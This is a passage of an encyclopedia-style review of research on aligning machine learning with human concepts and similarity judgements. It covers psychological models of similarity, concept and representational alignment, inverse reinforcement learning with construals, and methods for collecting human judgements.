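# Machine learning that learns from and aligns with human concepts and judgements

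## What labels leave out of human concepts

Machine learning from human concepts is research in computer science and cognitive psychology that trains AI systems on information about how people understand things. A concept here is a mental grouping, such as "animal" or "pneumonia", that lets a person treat different things as alike and reason about them. Most AI systems that recognise things learn little more than names. This research adds other human input, such as judgements of how alike two things are, or the findings an expert notes on the way to a diagnosis. Its proponents hope that these systems will group things roughly as people do, and that this will make their advice easier for doctors and other decision-makers to judge.

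### Supervised learning and representations

The usual way to teach a model human concepts is supervised learning. Engineers collect a large set of examples, such as photographs, and people label each one ("lizard", "fern", "spaniel"). The model takes in a photograph and outputs a probability for every label. An algorithm compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, to make the correct label slightly more probable. After enough rounds, the model usually also does well on photographs outside the training set.

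The comparison produces a single number, the loss, which training tries to make small. For classification the standard loss is

loss = −log q(y)

where y is the correct label and q(y) is the probability that the model gave it. Nothing else enters. If a model gives "lizard" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a lizard, the loss is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms), whether the remaining 0.4 went to "snake" or to "fern". Most people would call "snake" a near miss and "fern" a strange mistake. The loss is the same.

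Sometimes the information missing from labels is already available. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy in which a terrier is a dog and a dog is an animal. Ordinary training on ImageNet treats the categories as a flat list.

Before it labels a photograph, the model computes a representation, which is a list of numbers that encodes the input. One can think of this list as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a space in which two sheep lie close together and a sheep and a cake lie far apart. Nearness in the space represents similarity, which can be computed in several ways. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues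 (2024) multiply two images' lists number by number and add up the products, so a high total means that the images are alike.

The labels don't specify where in this space a classifier should put things. The classifier's last step draws boundaries between the labels, so the lizards only need to fall together on one side of a boundary. Whether their neighbours are snakes or ferns hardly affects the loss, so what ends up near them depends on whichever visual features happened to help tell the labels apart.

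*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same study, reports that ViT-B, a standard image classifier, represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. People group lizards with other animals, but the model's representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals only after further training on human-like similarity judgements. The original placement does no harm when the task is to tell lizards from ferns, but it can cause errors when the representation is used for a new task. If a system is given one photograph of a lizard as its only example of "animal" and extends the word to images with nearby representations, it may apply the word to a plant before a dog.

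### Similarity as distance, and the objections to it

Psychologists have long modelled similarity as distance. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, proposed that any set of stimuli has a psychological space in which distance predicts generalisation, the probability that a response learned to one item will carry over to another. This probability decays approximately exponentially with distance, as e^(−d) in suitable units. At distance 1 it is about 37% of its value at distance 0, and at distance 2 about 14%.

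Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, measure distance in a space derived from behavioural data, such as ratings or confusions. Multidimensional scaling produces this space by looking for an arrangement of points whose distances fit the data. Shepard also explained the shape of the curve, treating a concept as a region of the space. Someone who falls ill after eating a mushroom knows that some region is poisonous, but not how far it extends. The farther another mushroom lies from the first, the less likely the region is to include it.

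Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, had already questioned whether distance could describe similarity. A distance is the same in both directions, but Tversky found that similarity often is not. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Because this preference might be only a habit of speech, Tversky also asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with each pair in the opposite order for the second group. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, which means that if a is near b and b is near c, then a cannot be very far from c. Yet Jamaica is similar to Cuba in geography and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, while Jamaica and Russia had hardly anything in common.

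Context also affects which items people pick as most similar. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Tversky proposed that the third country changes how people group the set, and that the features behind the grouping then count for more. The shift in this example was unusually large; the average over 20 such comparisons was 9 percentage points. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, found the effect again in two pre-registered replications, but they also examined a rival explanation, which the percentages alone cannot distinguish from Tversky's. Norway resembles Sweden, so it may take votes from Sweden even if nobody's sense of similarity has changed.

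In place of distance Tversky offered the contrast model, which treats each object as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, and f measures how much a set of features stands out. Shared features raise similarity, and features that belong to only one of the objects lower it. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task. In "a is like b" people attend mostly to a, so α exceeds β. The many things that the students knew about China therefore count for less when China comes second, which explains the asymmetry in their judgements. The model also accommodates a seemingly contradictory result. In one group, 67% judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while in another group, 70% judged the two Germanys more different from each other. People knew more shared and unshared features of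 the Germanys than of Ceylon and Nepal, and they gave shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference.

Robert Nosofsky, another psychologist, kept the space and let context stretch it. In a common form of the model, the distance between items i and j is

d(i, j) = Σ w_k · |x_ik − x_jk|

where x_ik is the position of item i on dimension k and w_k is the attention that dimension k receives. Take two dimensions, "animal" and "green", each with the value 0 or 1. A green lizard is (1, 1), a fern (0, 1) and a brown dog (1, 0). With equal weights the lizard is exactly as far from the fern as from the dog. With a weight of 0.9 on "animal" and 0.1 on "green", its distance to the dog is 0.1 and its distance to the fern 0.9. Someone choosing paint might reverse the weights. Nosofsky, in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and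 categorization*, tested the idea by building a space for 16 stimuli from the errors people made in identifying them. The same space then accurately predicted how people sorted those stimuli in four different categorisation tasks, on the assumption that attention changed the similarities from task to task.

AI researchers have recently adopted the same fix. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) discusses images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With a picture of a deer as context, people pick the canoe as the odd one out. A model with fixed distances picks the dog, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. Letting the context image reweight the model's space raised its accuracy in predicting people's choices by up to 15%. Reweighting accounts for context but not for Tversky's asymmetries, because a weighted distance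 is still the same in both directions.

Much of the work on aligning models with people uses one fixed space, which can capture at best a kind of average over the contexts in which people judge. Muttenthaler and colleagues list neglect of context as a limit of their method. A fixed space is still a defensible simplification for many purposes, and Tversky likewise granted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings.

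### Levels of category

Human concepts also nest. The same pet is a poodle, a dog and an animal, and people move between these levels without effort. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that categories at one level, which they called basic, are both informative and distinct from their neighbours. Among household objects, "chair" is basic, "furniture" lies above it and "kitchen chair" below. Pieces of furniture have few attributes in common, so calling something furniture conveys little about it. Kitchen chairs have many attributes in common, but they share most of them with other chairs, so the narrower word adds little. Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 named objects at the three levels. In further experiments, they found that people use basic categories first when perceiving an object and that children name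 them earliest.

The favoured level varies from person to person. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts sort things in their own field into the narrower categories as fast as into the basic ones. A radiologist and a patient may therefore need different things from a system meant to share their concepts.

A label names something at one level of generality and leaves out the others. This fits what Muttenthaler and colleagues saw in image models, which captured relations among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, fairly well, but captured broad relations much less systematically. Dogs and fish, for example, look different but are both animals.

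### Answers, concepts and reasons

"Thinking like a person" can therefore mean several things. A system can give the same labels that a person would. It can organise concepts as people do, with the same things near each other and the same groups inside larger ones. Or it can base its answers on the same aspects of a case that people do.

A model can sort images into the same categories as people without organising those categories the way people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed 473 people sets of three images and asked which was the odd one out. Some sets could be solved by knowing the boundary of a single category. On these, image classifiers and models trained to match images with their captions agreed with people's majority choice 82% to 94% of the time, while an individual person agreed with the majority of the others 89% of the time. A model trained to write captions agreed 70%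 of the time. Other sets contained three broadly different things. On these, ViT-B, one of the image classifiers, matched the majority choice 36% of the time, compared with 62% for individual people and 33% for guessing. Testing ViT-B only on category boundaries would therefore have made its concepts seem close to human ones. Lampinen and Greff give an example of this kind of failure. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick out the starfish, but most vision models pick out the cat because of superficial features such as background colour and texture.

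A classifier can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) cites one that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Its makers deliberately produced this fault as a demonstration, by choosing training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. The classifier labels photographs of that kind correctly, so the fault appears only when someone shows it a wolf on grass or a husky in snow. The paper connects the problem to an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or any number of other things that fit what the linguist sees. A labelled photograph is ambiguous to a learning algorithm in much the same way.

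Rane and colleagues caution that a match between a model's representations and people's gives clues about the model's concepts but does not guarantee that the model uses them as people do. A model might represent wolves as similar to dogs and unlike snowdrifts, but its last step might still rely on snow to identify a wolf, because the representation encodes the background as well as the animal.

Learning which outputs people prefer is a different undertaking from all of these. In training from human feedback, a common method for chatbots, raters see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r, usually so that the probability of a rater choosing reply a over reply b is

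1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Further training then pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. Each comparison shows which reply someone preferred but almost nothing about how that person sorts things into categories. Suppose raters prefer a cautious reply to a question about whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The reward model may learn something of what they mean by "poisonous", or it may learn that replies with warnings tend to win, and the same comparisons can reward both. This ambiguity is one reason to work on concepts directly. Rane and colleagues go further, arguing that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

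## The research programmes and what each wants to match

The claim that shared concepts must come before shared values belongs to one of several research programmes that took shape between 2015 and 2025. All are motivated by the worry that a machine that categorises the world differently from people will misunderstand what people want, but they differ in what they try to match. Researchers in one hoped machines could acquire concepts the way people do. Others aim to make a machine's words mean what people mean by them, to give its representations the same structure as people's, or to have machines and people reason about each other's minds.

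Value alignment is agreement between what an AI system pursues and what people value. Concept alignment is agreement between a person and an AI system on the concepts they use to describe a situation. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a model, represent the same things as similar or different. Researchers sometimes use the last two terms interchangeably, but two systems can have one without the other, as in the case of the wolves and the snow.

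### Acquiring concepts the way people do

An AI system that acts on its own may need to respect things like well-being or rights, which nobody can define precisely enough to program. In a 2015 workshop paper, Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed a solution. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper*, the human brain seems to generate its concepts with a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms, so engineers might be able to build systems that form concepts by similar rules.

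*Concept Safety* (Sotala, 2015), a series of blog posts begun that April, considers the stronger possibility that there is a best way to organise the data for each task and kind of data, and that learners naturally tend towards it. People and machines would then arrive at similar concepts even if they learn by very different mechanisms. In a reply to a reader, Sotala added two conditions. The same organisation would have to be best for both living cells and digital computers, which Sotala thought unlikely in any literal sense, and the brain would need to have come close to that organisation. For some tasks it may have, since people combine sight and touch nearly as well as statistical theory allows. Sotala expected the brain to do worse at abstract mathematics, which is too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to it.

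If AI systems did not develop human-like concepts unaided, engineers could train them to. Sotala suggested teaching a classifier to recognise concepts from people's brain activity, then training an AI system under the constraint that the same classifier could recognise concepts in the system's internal states.

The later posts treat concepts as tools for achieving one's values, as does the introduction to Sotala's 2019 collection of the *Concept Safety* posts. This view is in tension with the hope that machines will naturally converge on human concepts, because a machine with different goals, or different means of reaching them, may form different concepts, including some that people lack.

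The Future of Life Institute's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* (2023) describes a $20,000 grant to Sotala to study whether machines can learn concepts as people do. Sotala planned a literature review and experiments. The project would apply existing deep learning methods to "moral concepts", those through which people define their moral values, and examine how far learning from reward shapes human concepts. Sotala later wrote that it had been unclear how to test the idea of natural convergence and that the work had not got very far. The programme mainly produced hypotheses, and its most developed result was a paper on how to define human values for a system meant to learn them. Other researchers have since trained models' representations to fit human data, though using similarity judgements instead of brain scans.

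### Meaning the same thing by a word

*Concept Alignment* (Rane and colleagues, 2024) sets the goal that talking with an AI system should work as well as talking with another person. It gives the example of a young child and an adult sharing juice. The child watches someone pour equal amounts into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall glass holds more because the child lacks the concept of volume. Both may want a fair division, but they will disagree about which division is fair. Adults can have the same problem. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both speak of "motion", but the Aristotelian wants to explain changes of quality, while the Newtonian wants to explain the mechanics of projectiles.

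The paper proposes using psychology to set a minimum standard for how machines understand concepts. Researchers would find out what one person can ordinarily assume that another understands by "apple": what an apple looks like, how it feels to hold and bite one, and how to use the word in a sentence. To meet that standard, engineers would connect a language model's words to images, sounds and movement. The paper cites PaLM-E as an encouraging example. This robotics model, built by adding robot sensor data to a language model, did well on robot tasks and on tasks that combine pictures and text. The system would also have to adjust its concepts during a conversation, as people do when they hear that the apple being discussed is green.

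*Concept Alignment* is a position paper that proposes a goal and lists methods worth trying, but reports no experiment of its own. The goal is conversation that works as well as human conversation, and it fits poorly with the paper's main argument. Following Quine, Rane and colleagues hold that fluent use of words cannot establish that two speakers share concepts, and they ask whether anyone should trust that ChatGPT means what people mean. Since conversation is itself use of words, a chatbot could reach the goal without settling whether it shares human concepts.

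### Comparing the layout of representations

In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) look for something easier to measure. They propose a common framework for comparing any two systems that represent information, whether people, brains or AI models. The paper's 33 authors come from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, fields that have often solved the same problems separately. An earlier version (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three tasks.

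Measuring means scoring how far two systems already agree, usually by presenting both with the same items. Cognitive scientists have compared the meanings of words across languages this way, and neuroscientists have compared human brains with those of other primates. Bridging means bringing two sets of representations into one shared space. Brain scans of different people do not line up point for point, so neuroscientists map them into a common space before pooling them. Engineers similarly map pictures and sentences into a single space so that a photograph can be compared directly with a caption. Increasing alignment means changing at least one of the systems so that it resembles the other. Engineers often do this when they train a small network to imitate a large one, and the same approach can bring a model closer to people.

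Representational alignment is not always a benefit. The survey reports that image models which recognise objects better often agree less with human similarity judgements. It also describes earlier work by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who found a U-shaped relationship between a model's alignment with people and its ability to learn a new task from a few examples. Highly aligned and highly misaligned models both did better than those in between. A small increase in alignment could therefore make a misaligned model a worse learner.

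By its publication in 2025, the agenda had produced the framework and a map of existing studies. Several of its authors have also taken the third task further by working on the retraining that moved an image model's representations of lizards closer to those of other animals. A later section covers this method in detail.

### Learning from people and teaching them

*Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) focuses on why a person chooses a particular word or example, which a fixed layout does not represent. It builds on research into how children learn from others. In one kind of experiment, children watch someone demonstrate a single function of a complicated toy. They then explore the toy less if the demonstrator claimed to know all about it than if the demonstrator was unfamiliar with it. They seem to reason that a knowledgeable,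 helpful teacher would have shown them any other functions.

Children also teach in this way. Suppose only 3 of a toy's 20 buttons play music. Children demonstrate all 20 to a learner who knows nothing about the toy, because showing only the three that work might suggest that every button does. If the learner already knows that most buttons do nothing, they demonstrate only the three.

Gweon and colleagues want machines to make similar inferences about the people who produce their training data. Someone might label a photograph "Golden Gate Bridge", "San Francisco" or "bridge", depending on what they recognise and who the label is for. A machine that took this into account could learn more from each label and give less weight to careless or malicious sources. A robot that hears "don't do that again!" while vacuuming would infer that its owner wants a nap and finish the job later, whereas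 a robot that took the words literally might never vacuum again.

The programme also covers machines as teachers. In 2016 AlphaGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that baffled expert players. To learn from such a system, people might need new concepts, as children do when they learn to count. In the other programmes, by contrast, the machine does most of the adapting. Gweon and colleagues also call for research on how people think about machines, since a good teacher has to know what the learner expects.

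Their paper is an opinion piece. Its experimental evidence on social inference comes from people, mostly children, and it leaves open how to build a machine that reasons in the same way. It adds an account of human input as communication, which suggests recording who gave a judgement, for whom and for what purpose.

### Why concepts might have to come before values

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest argument for putting concepts first. A machine cannot observe a person's values, so it has to infer them from what the person does. But people act on their own understanding of a situation, which may leave out things the machine knows. The same action can therefore follow from different combinations of values and concepts. If the machine assumes the wrong concepts, it can infer the wrong values, and more observations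 of the same kind will only make it more confident in them. In the paper's example, a person stands in a bicycle lane without realising what it is, and an observer who overlooks this possibility might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

Rane and colleagues state the problem in terms of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns behaviour that earns more of them. The inverse problem starts from behaviour and asks which rewards would explain it. Once a program has inferred that someone dislikes spinach from watching them eat at home, it can predict what they will order in a restaurant. The standard approach uses Bayes' rule:

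P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) · P(R) / P(ζ)

Here ζ is the sequence of situations and actions the observer has seen, and R is a candidate reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. P(R) is how probable the observer thought R was beforehand. To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer works out how someone with those rewards would plan, allows for some randomness, and multiplies the probabilities of the actions the person took.

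That calculation needs a model of the task, T, which gives the probability that each action leads to each new situation. The standard method assumes that the person plans with the same T as the observer. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. They draw on a psychological theory, developed by their co-author Mark Ho and others, in which people save effort by planning with a simplified picture of the task, called a construal. The observer now has two unknowns, the rewards R and the person's construal, written T̃:

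P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

To find out what the person values, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that include a given R.

A small invented case shows the difference. A walker takes the long way round a wall that has a gap in it. The observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the walker dislikes the gap or is indifferent to it. Someone who has noticed the gap takes the long route with probability 0.9 if they dislike it and 0.1 if they are indifferent. An observer who assumes that the walker noticed the gap gets

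0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90

and is fairly sure of the dislike. Now suppose that the observer allows a 50% chance that the walker never noticed the gap, in which case the long route is certain. There are four possibilities:

| Noticed the gap? | Attitude to the gap | Probability beforehand | Chance of the long route | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Dislikes it | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
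| Yes | Indifferent | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| No | Dislikes it | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
| No | Indifferent | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |

The two rows with dislike add up to 0.63. The long route is still some evidence of dislike, but it is much weaker, because a walker who hadn't noticed the gap would take that route anyway. The observer's probability that the walker didn't notice the gap has also risen, from 0.50 to 0.67.

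Allowing for the possibility that the walker didn't notice the gap can weaken this inference but cannot reverse it, which would take another kind of observation. Suppose a friend later points out the gap and the walker goes through it, which has a probability of 0.1 under dislike and 0.9 under indifference. The observer who allowed for an unnoticed gap now puts the probability of dislike at 0.16. The observer who didn't puts it at 0.50, because they still treat the first walk as strong evidence of dislike.

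Rane and colleagues also give a formula for how much can go wrong. They compare two policies, or rules for choosing actions, which a machine might learn from the same person: one learned with the construal taken into account and one without. On the real task, the difference in value between them is at most

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · D

where R_max is the size of the largest reward and D is the largest mismatch between the true task and the person's construal. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much future rewards count. The limit grows quickly as γ approaches 1: the factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. This is a ceiling, which shows that the loss can be large but not that it usually is.

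The paper uses a simulation to test whether the problem arises in practice. The simulation can be pictured as a city where Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard reachable only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and a naive observer concludes that she prefers it.

In the simulation, the city is a grid with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks. Lighter blue squares in the blocks, called "notches", let travellers through. The travellers either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, and they preferred either the pink or the yellow goal. Each of the four kinds of traveller crossed three grids.

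The hard case was a traveller who preferred pink but ignored the notches. This traveller reached pink in one grid and settled for yellow in the other two. A program that inferred only rewards wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that yellow was worth more. A program that inferred both rewards and construals gave the right answer, because unnoticed notches could explain the two trips to yellow, but only a preference for pink could explain the trip to pink. When travellers understood the notches, the two programs did equally well.

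The researchers then showed replays of the same journeys to 100 people and asked whether each traveller knew about the notches and whether they preferred pink to yellow. In the hard case, 70% correctly inferred the preference for pink. In each of the other three cases, 98% or 99% got the preference right. People's average answers about preference correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint program and 0.76 with those of the rewards-only program.

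The paper concludes that people reason about each other's concepts when they infer each other's goals. The experiment shows that most people can do this when prompted, but not how often they do it unprompted, because the instructions explained that travellers might overlook the notches and that a goal might therefore seem out of reach. The correlations rest on only four cases, too few to separate the two programs well. The hard case is better evidence, because the programs gave opposite answers and most people agreed with the joint program.

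Rane and colleagues describe this as a demonstration in a simple setting. They knew in advance which feature a traveller might overlook, and they wrote both construals into the program. A real street has far more features that someone might miss, and they left methods for handling larger sets of possible construals to future work.

### A test on moral judgements

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) used real judgements of value to test the related idea that a machine which finds the same things similar as people do will learn their values faster and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. The paper is not an independent check, because Sucholutsky and Griffiths also co-wrote the representational alignment agenda, the argument about construals and *Concept Alignment*.

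The authors imagine a household robot that steals some sweets and receives a scolding. It ought to conclude that other actions which people regard as similar are also wrong, without having to try each one. Their theoretical model makes this precise. In its simplest version a learner knows the scores of two actions, y₁ and y₂, and predicts the score of a new one as

c · (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k)

where c is the new action's similarity to each known action and k is the similarity of the known actions to each other. Suppose that both known actions score 30 points below neutral, and that people would put c at 0.6 and k at 0.5. The prediction is then −24. A learner that puts c at only 0.2 predicts −8 and treats the new action as nearly harmless. A learner that has c right but puts k at 0.1 predicts about −33. Both misjudged a similarity by 0.4, but the first mistake moved the prediction by 16 points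 and the second by about 9. Wynn and colleagues derive the same pattern for larger sets of actions: misjudging how new cases relate to old ones does more damage than misjudging how the old ones relate to each other.

The model measures error against what a learner with the teacher's similarities would predict. It assumes that those similarities are a good guide to the teacher's values, and only an experiment can show whether they are.

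The authors wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. They asked 200 people to rate how similar the actions were, and collected more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people scored the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty, with 20 people assigned to each quality. The authors then obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models. Representational alignment, measured as the correlation between a model's similarity scores and people's, was modest for every model, ranging from 0.06 to 0.40.

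The researchers gave each set of similarities to a simple learning program. At every step, the program chose one of ten actions, received a reward close to the human score and updated its predictions. It had 1,000 steps to learn about 25 of the actions. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 without letting it learn any more.

Programs with more human-like similarities generally did better, especially on the new actions. For morality, alignment correlated at 0.63 with the average score of the chosen actions and at −0.69 with the number of bad choices (actions that people scored below 50). As the theory predicted, similarities between old and new actions mattered most. When alignment was measured on those pairs alone, its correlation with the average score rose to 0.77. The results during learning were weaker. For morality and several other qualities, better-aligned programs scored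 higher on average but made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that these programs chose more actions just below the cut-off and far fewer terrible ones.

Better alignment did not help programs predict how difficult people would find new actions. This exception may arise because difficulty depends so much on who attempts the task.

The models that agree best with people may also be better language models in other ways, which could explain the correlations. Wynn and colleagues addressed this by gradually shifting each model's similarities towards the human ones, and performance improved for every model. They also ran a control in which the program used similarities based only on the length of each description. The table gives the number of bad choices in 1,000 steps. In the last two rows the reward was the length of the description, so a "bad" choice was one with a short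 description.

| Quality to learn | Similarities | Bad choices while learning | Bad choices among new actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | Human | 38 | 18 |
| Morality | Length | 594 | 438 |
| Compassion | Human | 57 | 410 |
| Compassion | Length | 650 | 562 |
| Length | Human | 72 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 31 | 531 |

People's similarity ratings helped a great deal with morality. During learning they were the worse choice for predicting length, as expected. Two actions can be alike in most respects but differ in how kind they are, and even with these ratings the program made bad choices about compassion in 41% of steps once it encountered new actions.

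Finally, nine chatbots chose actions directly after reading a list of earlier choices and their rewards. The relationship with alignment almost disappeared, with correlations of 0.10 for average reward and −0.16 for immoral choices. Most of the chatbots averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little room for improvement. The authors presume this is because the chatbots had been trained extensively on human preferences.

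All the human ratings came from English speakers in the United States and were averaged. The study therefore shows that similarity judgements can help a program learn a group's average values, but not whether they would help it learn the values of one person who differs from the group.

### Necessary, sufficient or only helpful

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the title of the 2023 argument, which calls concept alignment a "prerequisite" and so suggests that value alignment is impossible without it. In the grids, ignoring concepts caused a wrong inference when the traveller's picture of the task differed from the program's in a way that changed the route. When the two pictures agreed, the simpler program did just as well. Rane and colleagues come close to this weaker claim in their conclusion, writing that value alignment "may often be impossible" without concept alignment.

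The chatbot results in Wynn and colleagues' study are evidence against the idea that representational alignment is strictly required for acceptable choices. GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated only 0.40 with people's, and GPT-4o's only 0.36, yet chatbots of this kind made almost no immoral choices. A one-line request to rate how related two actions are may be a poor guide to a model's internal representations, so the chatbots' representations could have been more human-like than these numbers indicate. Even so, the chatbots made acceptable choices on this task without anyone having to raise their measured alignment. The choices were also easy, and harder dilemmas might reveal the differences.

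Shared concepts are not sufficient for alignment. A swindler has to understand what victims mean by "safe investment" and uses that understanding against them. Gweon and colleagues warn that a learner may meet a teacher who intends to deceive. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, a program that used people's similarity judgements still needed feedback to learn which actions people approve of, and for some qualities the feedback did not carry over well to new actions. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)". Their results support this for simple learning programs, but only weakly for chatbots.

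A system can also model someone's concepts without adopting them, just as an adult can predict which glass of juice a child will want without believing that the tall one holds more. The successful program in the grids kept the true map, notches included, and treated the simpler map as a hypothesis about the traveller. Planning with the simpler map would have made it less useful, since a guide who shared Alice's picture of the city could not have told her that the building was unlocked. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* blurs this distinction by saying that machines should align their representations with those of humans, since its own method only requires a machine to represent what the human has in mind.

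That lesser requirement can still be hard to meet. The program's designers had listed the possibility that a traveller had overlooked the notches, so the program could consider it. A system without such a list has to discover which distinctions people draw, and it cannot attribute to someone a distinction that it cannot represent. Asking people what they want avoids some of the guesswork about their behaviour, but the system then has to understand their words.

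When a system models human concepts but does not reason with them, people may struggle to check its reasons. For example, a diagnostic system might sort scans by patterns of its own and then translate the result into a radiologist's terms. The radiologist would understand the explanation, but it might not describe how the system reached its answer. For the radiologist to check that, the system would have to use the radiologist's concepts in its own reasoning.

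## Collecting human judgements

A diagnostic system can use a radiologist's concepts only if its designers have some record of them. People cannot simply write out their concepts, so researchers give them a task, such as saying which of two scans is more like a third, and infer the concepts from the answers. The main tasks differ in what researchers can learn from them and how much work they take.

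| Task | What a person does | Work for 100 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise rating | Rates how alike two items are, for example from 0 to 10 | 4,950 ratings, one per pair |
| Odd-one-out triplet | Picks the item that belongs least | 161,700 possible triplets, but a small sample is enough |
| Arrangement | Drags items around a screen so that similar ones lie close together | 100 placements for a first arrangement |
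| Labels for a soft label | Names the category of each item | 100 labels from each of many people |
| Confidence rating | Says how probable each label is | 100 sets of probabilities from each person |
| Concept annotation | Marks whether each item has a named property | 100 answers for each property |

### Judging items together

The traditional method is to have people rate every pair of items for similarity. *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2018) cites a comparison on 40 sounds in which rating pairs was slower but more accurate than sorting the sounds into piles. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, note that ratings suit only small sets, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. A rater's sense of the scale may also drift during a long session, since earlier pairs are no longer in view, and different raters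 may give different scores to pairs they find equally similar.

An odd-one-out question collects similarity judgements without a rating scale. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) explains that someone who picks the fern from a lizard, a snake and a fern has made two comparisons, judging that the lizard and the snake are each closer to the other than to the fern. The answer doesn't show how large either difference is. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) adds that people can answer without being able to put a number on similarity. Some evidence from another field, the evaluation of computer-generated gestures, suggests that choosing is easier than rating. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judging the quality of gestures took 25 seconds to choose between two and 31 seconds to rate them, and they agreed with each other more when choosing.

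The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of items, but researchers need only a fraction of them. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, estimate the number of questions as

n · d · log₂(n)

where n is the number of items and d the number of dimensions needed to describe them. For 128 items and 30 dimensions this is about 26,900 questions, compared with 341,376 possible triplets. Researchers can also choose triplets cleverly, but Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, found that simple changes to the screen layout did more for the quality of the results.

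Arranging items on a screen is quick because moving one picture changes its distance from all the others. However, a flat screen cannot show every pattern of similarity. For example, no more than three items can all be equally far from one another. Kriegeskorte and Mur therefore ask for several arrangements. A person first arranges the whole set. A program then selects items that ended up close together, such as a cluster of faces, and the person spreads just those across the whole screen. This helps because a small slip of the mouse affects short distances proportionally more than long ones. The program combines the arrangements into one table of dissimilarities, using only the ratios between distances on each screen. *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019) cautions that people probably arrange things only roughly, so it may be safer to use just the order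 of the distances.

### Judging items one at a time

Suppose ten people label a blurry photograph, and seven choose "lizard" and three choose "snake". Researchers usually keep only the majority label, but they can record the split as a soft label, with 0.7 for "lizard" and 0.3 for "snake". Choosing a label is easy for each person, but soft labels require many people per photograph.

A confidence rating asks one person for those probabilities directly. This takes fewer people but more effort from each, and people may differ in what they mean by "70% sure". The two methods can also give different results, because counts measure how much people disagree with each other, while confidence ratings measure how unsure each person is. If ten people each think that the animal is 70% likely to be a lizard, all ten will label it "lizard", so the counts will be unanimous even though the average confidence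 is 70%.

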